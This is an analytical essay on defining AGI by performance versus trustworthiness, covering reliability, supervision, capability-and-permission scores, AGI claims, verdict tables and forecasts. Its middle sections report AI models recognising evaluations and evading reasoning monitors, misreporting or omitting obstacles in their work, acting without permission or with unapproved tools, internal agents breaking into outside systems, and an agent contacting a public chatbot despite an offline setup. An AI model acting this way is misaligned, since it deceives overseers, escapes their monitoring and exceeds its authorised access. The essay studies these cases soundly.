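Another argument for separating trustworthiness from intelligence is that people can be intelligent without being trustworthy. An able swindler can work out what his victims want to hear, keep a dozen false stories consistent, and change his plan when someone gets suspicious. This takes memory, planning and social understanding, so he is clearly intelligent, although nobody should trust him with money. If trustworthiness were part of intelligence, becoming honest would in itself make him more intelligent, which is implausible.

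Morris and colleagues expect worries about deception to grow at the top of their scale, because a system that outperforms its operators at most things might be able to deceive them in pursuit of a badly specified goal. A definition of AGI that excluded untrustworthy systems would leave out the ones people most need to be warned about.

But the swindler's skill is dependable, even though he is dishonest. If he mixed up his stories with every tenth victim, he would soon be in prison and we would think less of his ability. So his example is a good reason to leave honesty out of intelligence, but not reliability.

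### Is unreliable competence still competence?

At a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that competence includes more than accuracy. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) lists four other things that matter when people deploy an AI agent. They match the four dimensions that Rabanser and colleagues measure: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Narayanan said that when we call a human worker competent, we mean "all of these things, not just accuracy".

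His example is an agent that is 70% accurate. Suppose it processes 1,000 invoices and gets 300 wrong. If those are all the invoices in foreign currencies, the company can give them to a clerk and let the agent handle the other 700 unsupervised. If another agent also gets 300 wrong but the mistakes could be anywhere, the clerk has to check all 1,000, which might take as long as processing them without the agent. None of the agent benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined would distinguish between these two agents, because their accuracy is the same.

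Morris and colleagues partly agree. One reason they didn't accept the language models of 2023 as full AGIs was that a model doesn't yet perform well enough if it can write code or do mathematics but isn't reliably correct. They leave permission to act alone out of their definition of AGI, but they count at least some reliability as part of performance.

How reliable someone must be to count as competent depends on the work. A mathematician who has nine useless ideas and one that leads to a proof is very competent, because she can discard the rest, but a pharmacist who gets one prescription in ten right is dangerous. Narayanan makes a related distinction between agents that automate work and agents that collaborate with people. Someone who wants help with a short story may prefer an agent that suggests something different each time. So the claim that unpredictable competence isn't competence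 is right when mistakes are hard to find or undo, but too strong when they're easy to discard. General intelligence covers both kinds of work, so a definition should set the required reliability for each task.

### Knowing one's limits

A doctor who says she isn't sure about an unfamiliar rash knows something an overconfident colleague doesn't, even if both would guess the same diagnosis. Morris and colleagues treat such self-knowledge as a mental ability. They leave physical skills out of their requirements for AGI but include knowing when to ask for help, and they would test how well a system predicts its results beforehand and judges them afterwards.

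Self-knowledge is probably the best argument for including part of trustworthiness in intelligence, because it is plainly cognitive and strongly affects whether anyone can let a system act alone. It also adds a demanding requirement to performance definitions, since Rabanser and colleagues found that newer agents were no better at spotting their own wrong answers on the harder of their two benchmarks.

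But knowing a limit is different from respecting it. A swindler knows that the investment fund he is selling doesn't exist, and an AI system could similarly recognise that it lacks permission to do something and do it anyway. Testers should therefore measure separately whether a system notices a limit and whether it then stops, and only the noticing is clearly part of intelligence.

### Performance under supervision

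Suppose a system completes 100 bookkeeping tasks while an accountant watches, and she has to correct ten of them. The system has shown that it can do 90 alone, so a tester who gives it credit for all 100 overestimates its ability. That should hold under both kinds of definition.

If she only watched, the system has shown that it can do all 100, but we don't know whether it would work as carefully with nobody there. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. OpenAI found that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. thezvi concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, we should assume future versions will always know when they are being tested. That is a strong conclusion to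 draw from one comparison between two models, but even a modest increase in recognising tests makes good behaviour in them weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Someone who wants to keep trustworthiness separate from general intelligence can accept all this. Uncertainty about how a system will behave on its own is a reason not to let it act alone, but it doesn't make the system less capable.

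### A trusted specialist and an untrusted generalist

Narayanan thinks that, for now, an AI agent can have at most two of three properties: being general-purpose, working unsupervised, and handling high-stakes tasks. A driverless taxi does high-stakes work unsupervised, but it can only drive. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion is using a general-purpose system for a high-stakes task, but she makes the decision herself. An agent that sorts someone's holiday photos may be general-purpose and unsupervised, but little goes wrong if it fails. AGI in the trust-based sense would need all three. The rule is a rough generalisation about today's agents, and Narayanan hopes reliability will keep improving.

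The taxi isn't an AGI under either kind of definition, since both require breadth. But it suggests that Morris and colleagues' autonomy table is incomplete. They link full autonomy only to Exceptional AGI or superintelligence, but a narrow system can get close to full autonomy much sooner, since its engineers only have to make it dependable at one job. Morris and colleagues would probably accept this, because they also say a fully self-driving car would likely count as Exceptional or Superhuman narrow AI.

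OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra had nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The company planned to release it in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without asking permission or use outside tools when that might be unsafe.

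The decision followed several incidents with other OpenAI models. In the summer, hundreds of the company's internal agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face when they were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test. Organisations including the United Nations and the Australian government later found that OpenAI's agents had gained access to their websites. Many of the publicly known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never intended to release.

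Then on 20 September an agent in training contacted a public chatbot, although OpenAI had intended it to work offline. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had added precautions. OpenAI says the agent wasn't GPT-6.1 Astra.

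Most people can understand the statement that GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable and less trustworthy than the model before it. If trustworthiness were part of capability, the statement would be close to a contradiction. This is some evidence that we already use two separate concepts, although it's only evidence about how people talk.

The model's two faults affect the dispute differently. If an agent says it has backed up the files when it hasn't, it has failed at the task, and a careful performance test would record a failure. But if an agent finishes a task by using a service it had no permission to use, a test that looks only at the result would record a success.

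Jain described a trade-off for developers, who want a model to stay within its scope but also to keep trying when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what OpenAI calls "laziness". A test that rewards finished tasks rewards this persistence but may not penalise a model for exceeding its scope. A developer who aims only at a performance definition could therefore make a system worse under the trust-based one.

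A single test of conduct can mislead too. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Astra overstepped less often than GPT-5.6 Sol did without its usual safeguards. But Mint also reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The tests used different situations, so both results could be right, and neither shows how Astra would behave in general.

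OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. In the safety report that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards. A release therefore shows that a company accepts the risk of the model and its safeguards together, but not that the model deserves trust on its own.

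### Too much trust and too little

People's actual trust in a system is an even worse guide, because they often misjudge what it can do. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an AI agent. Users also hesitated to give instructions because they couldn't tell how far the agent would go, which Shome and colleagues call "prompt gambling". Users who take over too late are relying on the agent too much, and those who are afraid to give it a task may be relying on it too little.

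The study of doctors and GPT-4 described earlier looks like a case of too little trust. Doctors who could use the model improved only about a ninth as much as they could have by copying its answers. Some may have distrusted good advice, though others may have asked the model less useful questions than the researchers did.

Companies have made the opposite mistake. Narayanan says many companies that rushed to automate business processes with agents are now discovering the limits and costs, including legal liability when an agent deletes important data. Keeping a person in charge doesn't prevent this mistake. Morris and colleagues list over-reliance as a risk when AI is a tool and over-trust as a risk when it is a consultant, though they don't measure either.

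Too much trust can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 100 of 10,000 documents. Users who trust the agent and check only a tenth of the documents will find about 10 with mistakes. If they forget how little they checked, they will think the error rate is 0.1% instead of 1%, and may decide to check even less.

Low use isn't good evidence that AI is untrustworthy either. Narayanan points out that companies also have to connect AI to their existing systems and supply it with unwritten professional knowledge, and that regulations sometimes forbid its use. The trustworthiness of electric motors had little to do with why factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity. Owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work.

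There may be good reasons not to let even a trustworthy system act alone. Narayanan thinks a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be disastrous for human dignity and democratic government, whether or not the AI is aligned. If he is right, we could be justified in not letting a system run a company even when we have good reason to trust it to do so well.

### Two scores

Since ability and permission can differ so much, one compromise is to report both. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, developed at the oil company ExxonMobil, that gives each system one rating for what it can do and another for what the company lets it do. The paper compares an AI agent to an employee who is fully able to do a job but still needs approval before acting.

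| Level | Capability | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns or does simple reasoning | Does one limited task when a person calls on it |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | Gives advice, which people carry out |
| 3 | Plans, uses tools and completes tasks that people define | Acts under supervision, with approval, reversible steps or other protection |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving each step |
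| 5 | Runs and adapts an entire operation | Makes its own decisions within policies that people set beforehand |

Reviewers first rate the system's capability, which sets the highest permission level it can have. They then consider how much harm it could do, whether people could reverse its actions, and who would be accountable. If the risk is unacceptable, they choose a lower level. If it's unacceptable even at level 1, the developers have to redesign the system. The company used this process to hold back a data-engineering agent that had scored high on capability. Zheng and colleagues expect most agents to stay at the first three permission levels.

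How much freedom an agent can have depends heavily on whether people can undo its actions. An agent that edits code under version control can have more freedom than one that controls a chemical process, even if the same model runs both. A model could therefore have one capability score but a different permission score for each job.

Scoring capability and permission separately handles most of the difficult cases. The swindler scores high on capability and low on permission. GPT-6.1 Astra could score at least as high as its predecessor on capability while OpenAI withheld permission to release it.

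The capability ceiling works less well for some specialised systems. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, is a pattern recogniser, so it would probably be at level 1 for capability and could have only level 1 permission. Zheng and colleagues assume that at this level the person who called on the system can correct its mistakes directly. But clinics use IDx-DR because they may have nobody who can interpret the photograph. People rely heavily on the system's answer even though it doesn't start or plan anything.

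The permission score also doesn't show why a system has little freedom. The system might deceive its users, or it might be honest and reliable but work in a chemical plant where one mistake could be fatal. Another company that wants to use the same system for accounting needs to know which it is. Developers who publish the two scores should therefore include the evidence behind the permission, such as how often the system fails, recognises its failures and oversteps its instructions.

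## Has AGI arrived under each definition?

Between 2023 and September 2026, researchers, investors and executives announced at least seven times that AGI had arrived. None claimed that people could safely leave a system to do high-stakes work alone. Most defined AGI loosely by performance, and two did not define it.

### The claims

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had arrived, based on the breadth of what language models could do. According to Musser, they pointed out that the models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, because a model that learns to predict the next word also has to learn a lot about the world. He thinks a language model has no division between language and reasoning. People do, so someone who loses their speech to brain damage may still play chess. Joscha Bach, an early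 AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet. His objection is about how efficiently models learn, so it doesn't affect a definition based only on the range of things they can do.

In January 2026, the venture-capital firm Sequoia defined AGI as the ability to figure things out, a similarly loose definition that includes no list of tasks to test and no pass mark.

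The podcaster Lex Fridman suggested the billion-dollar-company test that Jensen Huang accepted in March, asking about an AI that could start and run such a company, Mint reports. Huang answered that an AI agent might create an app that billions of people used for a while, and added, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%, according to R&D World. In 2023 he had offered a different test, whether AI could do about as well as a typical person on basic intelligence tests. His March claim was a prediction, since he didn't point to any company an AI had built. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg in September that Astra's ability to build one was still "a hypothetical".

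Greg Brockman came closer to a usable definition in the spring, when he said he was "70 to 80% there". He expected AGI to remain uneven but to have a minimum level of ability at almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, R&D World reported. By that standard, whether a system counts as AGI would depend on its worst results. By September he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." But the AGI Society, a research association, found that neither he nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or the evidence required. OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. On the day Huang declared that AGI had arrived, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and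 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

The consultancy Forrester did publish its criteria in advance, in August 2025. It defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools. In Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, two analysts conclude that Astra has reached the first of four stages. They were impressed that it wrote its own software libraries while playing unfamiliar games, but they admit that it loses what it learns when the session ends and collaborates unreliably. The first stage only requires a system to work within a specific domain under close supervision. That stage may be useful to identify, but "general" is an odd word for a system that only has to work in one domain, and people can't trust a system to work alone if it needs close supervision.

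### The argument in Nature

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a much more careful case in a commentary in the journal Nature in early 2026. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California San Diego, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* both summarise it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.
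2. Individual humans are generally intelligent, although none of them is perfect or has mastered every field. An AGI doesn't have to be perfect or universal either.
3. There is no exact threshold, but there are clear cases. Humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't.
4. We judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. We should judge machines in the same way.
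5. The evidence comes in three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation, the next is expert work in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary discovery, which few humans achieve.
6. Leading language models have reached the first two tiers, and we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. So the models have it too.

For the lowest tier, they could cite a March 2025 Turing test by other researchers at the same university, in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

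Chen and colleagues also answer common objections. They argue that a model can be intelligent without a body, since Stephen Hawking's paralysis didn't make him less intelligent. They say it can also be intelligent without setting its own goals, like the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Nor do they think slow learning rules out general intelligence, since a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who took a year. They also think it is unfair to demand perfect reliability of models when we don't demand it of people. They would therefore reject a trust-based definition of general intelligence, although they think growing autonomy makes responsible design urgent.

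In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to the fourth step. He argued that a big enough look-up table, with a stored reply to every possible message, could hold a perfect conversation without being intelligent. Such a table couldn't exist in practice, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 strings of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. But Maudlin is probably right that behaviour alone can't prove intelligence, and that we should also consider what we know about how a machine produces its answers. The objection matters less to someone who only wants to know what work a system can do.

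Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, then call it bias when critics ask for motor skills, which humans have. They could avoid this problem by limiting their definition to digital tasks.

Will Conner thought they had dismissed autonomy too quickly, since general intelligence might require forming new goals in new situations. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises them for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters because someone could agree that an oracle is intelligent and still deny that it is AGI under OpenAI's charter, which requires "highly autonomous systems".

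Gary Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro replied in Nature. In a longer version online, they argue that AGI originally required robust competence in unfamiliar situations and that Chen and colleagues changed its meaning. (Gubrud's 1997 definition, older than those they cite, was more about replacing people at work.) They add that programs have passed versions of the Turing test by fooling inexperienced judges.

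In a 2025 experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers. Newer models may do better, but the experiment shows how a system could match people's answers and still be riskier to leave unsupervised.

The weakest part of the Nature argument is the move from the fifth step to the sixth. Chen and colleagues start with "almost all" cognitive tasks, but their evidence covers only a selection, including many that models do especially well. Such a selection might be enough to judge a person, but AI systems can succeed at hard tasks and still fail at easy ones. Before Astra came out, Todd thought that AI systems were worse than almost everyone at managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as organising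 a contractor to redo a bathroom.

### The denials

Marcus calls this kind of inference the fallacy of composition. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, he argued that success in mathematics is weak evidence of success elsewhere, because mathematics is unusually easy for developers to train on. They can generate endless problems and check the answers automatically, which they can't do for military strategy. After the release, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and said the key question was how robust its new abilities were. The model's success at unfamiliar games weakens the idea that progress is limited to mathematics and code, but those games have definite goals that a computer can check.

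Toby Walsh's denial was also partly a prediction, because he said Astra would fail at things an eight-year-old can do. He told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because of the word "general". His standard is demanding, since one simple failure would be enough to disqualify a system, but it is fair if AGI has to match all human cognitive abilities.

Rebecca Johnson has a different reason for not believing Astra is AGI. She says no definition or measurement is stable enough to judge it against. Strictly speaking, that is a reason to withhold a verdict rather than to answer no.

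Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. This is mixed evidence on whether AGI has arrived under a performance definition. A system that could do everything Goertzel can do at a computer would be extremely capable, but he was describing only the tasks he had given it.

In Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, Manolo Remiddi defines AGI as "the point where you can trust the output without checking" and says we aren't there. A better score on a puzzle benchmark wouldn't show that AI meets this definition.

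### Ten tasks from a bet

When Huang announced AGI, Marcus responded with a list of ten tasks. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had drawn it up in 2024 for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Four of them closely follow Marcus's 2022 offer to Musk: understanding a film (and laughing at the right moments), understanding a novel, writing bug-free code and formalising proofs. The other six fall into three groups:

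- factual writing: write short biographies and legal briefs without inventing facts or cases
- learning: master the basics of a new video game within hours
- exceptional work: with little or no human help, write Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays, and make Nobel-calibre discoveries

According to the AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage regard success on at least eight of the tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Only seven of the tasks don't require work at the level of a major prize, so a system has to do at least one that does, and almost every human would fail the test.

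Forrester therefore accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus also helped develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult. The criticism is fair if the ten tasks are supposed to define AGI. But passing eight could be strong evidence of general intelligence without being necessary for it, just as a Nobel Prize is for being clever. In that case, a low score doesn't show that a system isn't AGI.

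Before the release, Marcus said he would be surprised if Astra managed even five. Afterwards he counted one or two, according to *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived*, a short news summary. Marcus has a stake in the bet, so an independent count would be better.

On the public evidence, Astra has a plausible claim to a few of the tasks. OpenAI used it to formalise and verify a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. That is relevant to the proof task, but one proof doesn't show that Astra can handle any proof it is given. The ARC-AGI-3 games are relevant to the video-game task, but they are much simpler than most commercial games. For legal briefs, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes a testimonial from OpenAI's announcement, in which Niko Grupen of the legal AI company Harvey says Astra spots unsupported assumptions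 as a careful lawyer would. Even with credit for all three tasks, Astra would be well short of eight.

### Comparing the evidence

The Navier–Stokes solution also shows how easily people can credit one system with another's work. The proposed proof, which other mathematicians still had to examine, came from a more capable internal OpenAI model, so the AGI Society doesn't credit Astra with it. If we combined the best results of several systems, we might describe an AGI that nobody had built.

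A week after the release, the society published a comparison of Astra against a long list of proposed tests, some decades old. For Turing's imitation game, it relied on results from earlier GPT models. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the society separated direct tests of Astra from results for earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable evidence. The society concluded that the published evidence didn't yet establish that Astra was AGI. This is more cautious than saying Astra isn't AGI, because nobody had tried many of the tests on it.

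In June 2026, Aguilera Briones examined how much the verdict depends on the definition by judging a simplified claim against five kinds of definition. The claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| What the definition measures | Aguilera Briones's verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on chosen tasks | Could be true, if people accept the tasks as broad enough |
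| Replacement of human labour | Undecided without evidence that AI can replace workers broadly |
| Position on DeepMind's scale | Not established; the systems rated were only Emerging |
| A full profile of mental abilities | Not established; long-term memory was too weak |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | Not established; the best 2025 competition entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 |

Aguilera Briones argues that the claim sounds convincing because it uses the term "well-educated adult" from a demanding definition, even though it is based on tests of only some of the tasks such an adult can do.

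The paper also grades the definitions on whether they are testable, broad, clear about autonomy, specific about the comparison group and stable over time. None gets top marks on every criterion. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, and says that others need to apply the framework before anyone can call it validated. The evidence is from 2024 and 2025, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have since removed the reason for the last verdict in the table, though they don't prove the opposite.

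### The verdicts

The table below applies the main definitions to the best systems of 2026. "Undecidable" means the evidence is missing or the definition leaves out something a tester would need to know.

| Definition | Most relevant evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas: can attempt an open-ended range of requests | Language models since 2023 | Met |
| Nature commentary: broad competence like an individual person's | Expert results in several fields | Met by its tiers of evidence, but not shown for "almost all" tasks |
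| Forrester's competent AGI: learns, collaborates and builds tools under supervision | Astra does all three, some of them barely | Met |
| Goertzel and Pennachin's book: solves varied and new problems, with some self-understanding | Astra learns new games; no agreed test of self-understanding | Undecidable |
| Huang in March: can create a billion-dollar company | No demonstration | Undecidable |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms humans at most valuable work | GPT-5.5 matches professionals, but on fully specified assignments | Undecidable |
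| METR: most non-physical work at expert level, including projects lasting months | Time horizons unreliable above 16 hours | Undecidable |
| Burnell and colleagues: above the median in ten faculties | No complete set of tests | Undecidable |
| DeepMind's Competent AGI: median skilled adult on a wide range of tasks | No task list and no rating for Astra | Undecidable |
| Ng: does a surprise job as well as a skilled human | No set number of jobs | Undecidable |
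| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as people do | Near-perfect on puzzle games, but most skills untested | Undecidable |
| Mann: passes as an employee in about half a basket of jobs | Benchmarks don't include a month or more on the job | Undecidable |
| Hassabis: pretty much any cognitive task humans can do | What Astra learns disappears after the session | Not met |
| Legg's minimal AGI: cognitive tasks most people typically do | The same weakness | Not met |
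| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks in ten domains | GPT-5 scored 57%; lasting memory still a weakness | Not met |
| Keep the Future Human's full AGI: top-expert level at essentially everything, without oversight | Gaps in both memory and conduct | Not met |
| Shipper: worth running continuously | Shipper says agents are nowhere near this | Not met |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | One or two, by Marcus's reported count | Not met |
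| Trust: surgery with nobody checking | A robot did one phase on eight dead pig gallbladders | Not met |
| Trust: drug development with nobody checking | AI chose a target and designed a compound; people did the rest | Not met |

The verdicts on Hassabis's and Legg's definitions depend on what we count as memory. If a system can use its saved notes well weeks later, a tester who counts those notes as memory might call both cases undecidable. Hendrycks and colleagues don't count them, so the verdict on their definition would stay the same.

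The charter's definition was also hard to classify. Todd thinks we clearly haven't met it, because that would require us to prefer an AI to a human for almost any job. But the charter refers only to "most" work, and Todd was writing about models older than Astra. The answer is still more likely to be no, or not yet, because the charter also requires a high degree of autonomy.

### Missing evidence and missing abilities

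Some of the undecidable cases would be easy to resolve with enough money. Researchers could build the missing tests for Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties, or give an agent some capital and see whether it starts a billion-dollar company. Other cases need a better definition first. For example, testing can't settle whether Astra is Competent on DeepMind's scale until someone lists the tasks.

Existing results may be a poor guide to ordinary use. Diario TI says OpenAI ran its evaluations in research environments or through its API, and warns that Astra may behave differently in ChatGPT. A user could therefore encounter a failure that didn't occur in the tests, or not see an ability that Astra showed in them.

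No robot has shown that it can perform a whole operation on a patient by itself, so the ability that the surgery test requires is missing. Even if a robot could do this, nobody would yet have evidence that it failed rarely enough to pass.

Missing evidence affects the two kinds of definition differently. If nobody has tested a system's memory, we can't tell whether the system meets a performance definition, because its memory might be good or bad. Under a trust-based definition, a system doesn't count as AGI until there is evidence that it can be trusted to act alone. For example, we wouldn't be right to let a surgical robot operate alone if nobody had tested it.

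One strange consequence is that a system can become AGI without changing. Suppose a robot is in fact safe enough, and a hospital finishes the trial that proves it on a Friday. Under the trust-based definition, the robot becomes AGI that day, whereas under a performance definition it was AGI all along and we only just found out. Someone who dislikes this could define AGI by whether a system is trustworthy, even if nobody knows that it is. Then we couldn't tell whether an untested robot was AGI, but a hospital would still be wrong to use it.

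### Changing the humans or the success rate

Making a definition stricter can't change the verdict from "not met" to "met". A system that fails at something nearly everyone can do also fails when compared with the top tenth of people. A stricter comparison group therefore matters mostly for definitions that are currently met.

The Nature claim is the clearest example. Expert results in several fields are impressive when the standard is an individual person, but if the standard is the top tenth in every field, the verdict changes to undecidable at best, because those results don't show what a model can do in the other fields. The verdicts on GPT-5.5 at GDPval's assignments and Astra at the ARC-AGI-3 games would also become undecidable, because neither test compared the system with the top tenth of people. Agüera y Arcas's and Forrester's verdicts wouldn't change, since neither definition specifies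 a human percentile.

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 99.9% changes more verdicts.

| Task and system | At 50% | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour software task, GPT-5.6 Sol | Probably met: the horizon is 11.3 hours | Not met: the horizon is about a minute |
| Matching a professional on a set assignment, GPT-5.5 | Met: 84.9% | Not met |
| Prescription renewal that a doctor accepts, Doctronic | Met: 97% | Not met |
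| One phase of gallbladder removal on dead pig organs, SRT-H | Met: 8 out of 8 | Undecidable: needs about 3,000 clean trials |

The one-minute figure comes from Ord's half-life model, so it is probably too long. A robot that failed half the time would have only a 1 in 256 chance of succeeding on all eight pig gallbladders, so the result is good evidence of a success rate above 50%.

Forrester's verdict would also change to "not met" at 99.9%, because its analysts say Astra collaborates unreliably. Agüera y Arcas's verdict would stay the same, since a model can attempt almost any request and still often get it wrong.

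A 99.9% success rate isn't a sensible requirement for every task. If two equally good accountants do the same assignments, a judge will prefer each one's work about half the time, so neither could match or beat the other 999 times in 1,000. For work like this, it would be better to require that 99.9% of assignments be free of serious mistakes, such as leaving out a company's debts, and to allow other differences.

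## How does the definition change forecasts and contracts?

People forecast when AI will meet a definition of AGI, bet on the date, and write the term into contracts. In each case, the wording of the definition can matter as much as the technology. On 26 October 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting platform Metaculus was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first "general" one.

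### Two questions on Metaculus

The forecast dates differ because the questions use different criteria. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* gives the original wording of the easier question. Manifold, another forecasting site, copies the harder question's criteria in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*

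| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and language | Score 90% at working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to | Score 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large set of exam questions |
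| Problem solving | Match the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics, from images of the pages | Solve 90% of a set of programming problems at job-interview level |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using a robot |

Both questions require a single system rather than a bundle of specialised programs, but they compare it with different groups of people. The easier question's author thought a typical college-educated person could easily meet all four criteria, while the harder question's criteria only have to be achievable by "at least some humans".

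Nobody has settled the easier question yet, even though AI systems passed most school mathematics tests long ago. One obstacle is a rule that the system's training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams. A model trained on much of the public internet has probably seen more than that, so it could answer every test question correctly and still not qualify. Another obstacle is that the Loebner Prize has stopped running. Forecasters therefore have to predict whether anyone will arrange suitable tests, as well as what AI will be able to do.

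If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. They can vote long after the system appears, because the official date is when someone first publicly described it. This is why forecasters in October could put a quarter of the probability on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. They evidently thought a qualifying system might already exist.

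The median forecasts have also moved in different directions. In August 2025, the median for Metaculus's question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) was April 2027. The table continues with figures from Anthony's question page and Metaculus's later lists of AGI questions.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
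| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

AI improved quickly between August 2025 and July 2026, but the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved later by 16 months. This was probably because nobody had met the odd requirements, and each month without a result ruled out some early dates and made others less plausible. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, both medians moved earlier, one by about a year and the other by about two.

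Metaculus also asks how long it will take to get from weak AGI to superintelligence, and the median answer is 28 months. Counting from September 2027, superintelligence would arrive in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first "general" AI. Adding medians is a rough method, and far fewer people answered the superintelligence question. Still, the result makes some sense, because a system could excel at research before anyone got it to build the model car.

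Metaculus forecasts about human-level conversation don't agree with its "general AI" forecast. In October 2025, the page for Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (2020) showed an 85% chance that an AI would pass that test by 2030. It also listed a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity", which Metaculus judges by another adversarial test, before 2040. That same month, forecasters gave a 25% chance that the first general AI would arrive after June 2045. Someone could quote any of these figures as Metaculus's forecast for human-level AI.

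### Tasks and occupations

The largest gap comes from a survey of AI researchers by a group called AI Impacts. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published by RAND, give the dates by which the median respondent expected a 50% chance:

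| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The forecast date for machines doing every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but in the 2023 survey it was 69 years later.

Sarma and colleagues say in their summary that automating all labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. (Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers checked it.) But respondents to both questions were supposed to consider feasibility, not adoption, so deployment shouldn't account for the gap. Elsewhere the review attributes it to how the survey framed the question, which is a better explanation. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of a surgeon with a patient, and all the things that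 might go wrong, while "task" makes them think of something small and well defined. If so, some respondents may have been answering a question about trust without realising it.

Even under a single definition, different framings moved estimates by 10 to 15 years, so neither 2047 nor 2116 is a precise measurement of what AI researchers believe.

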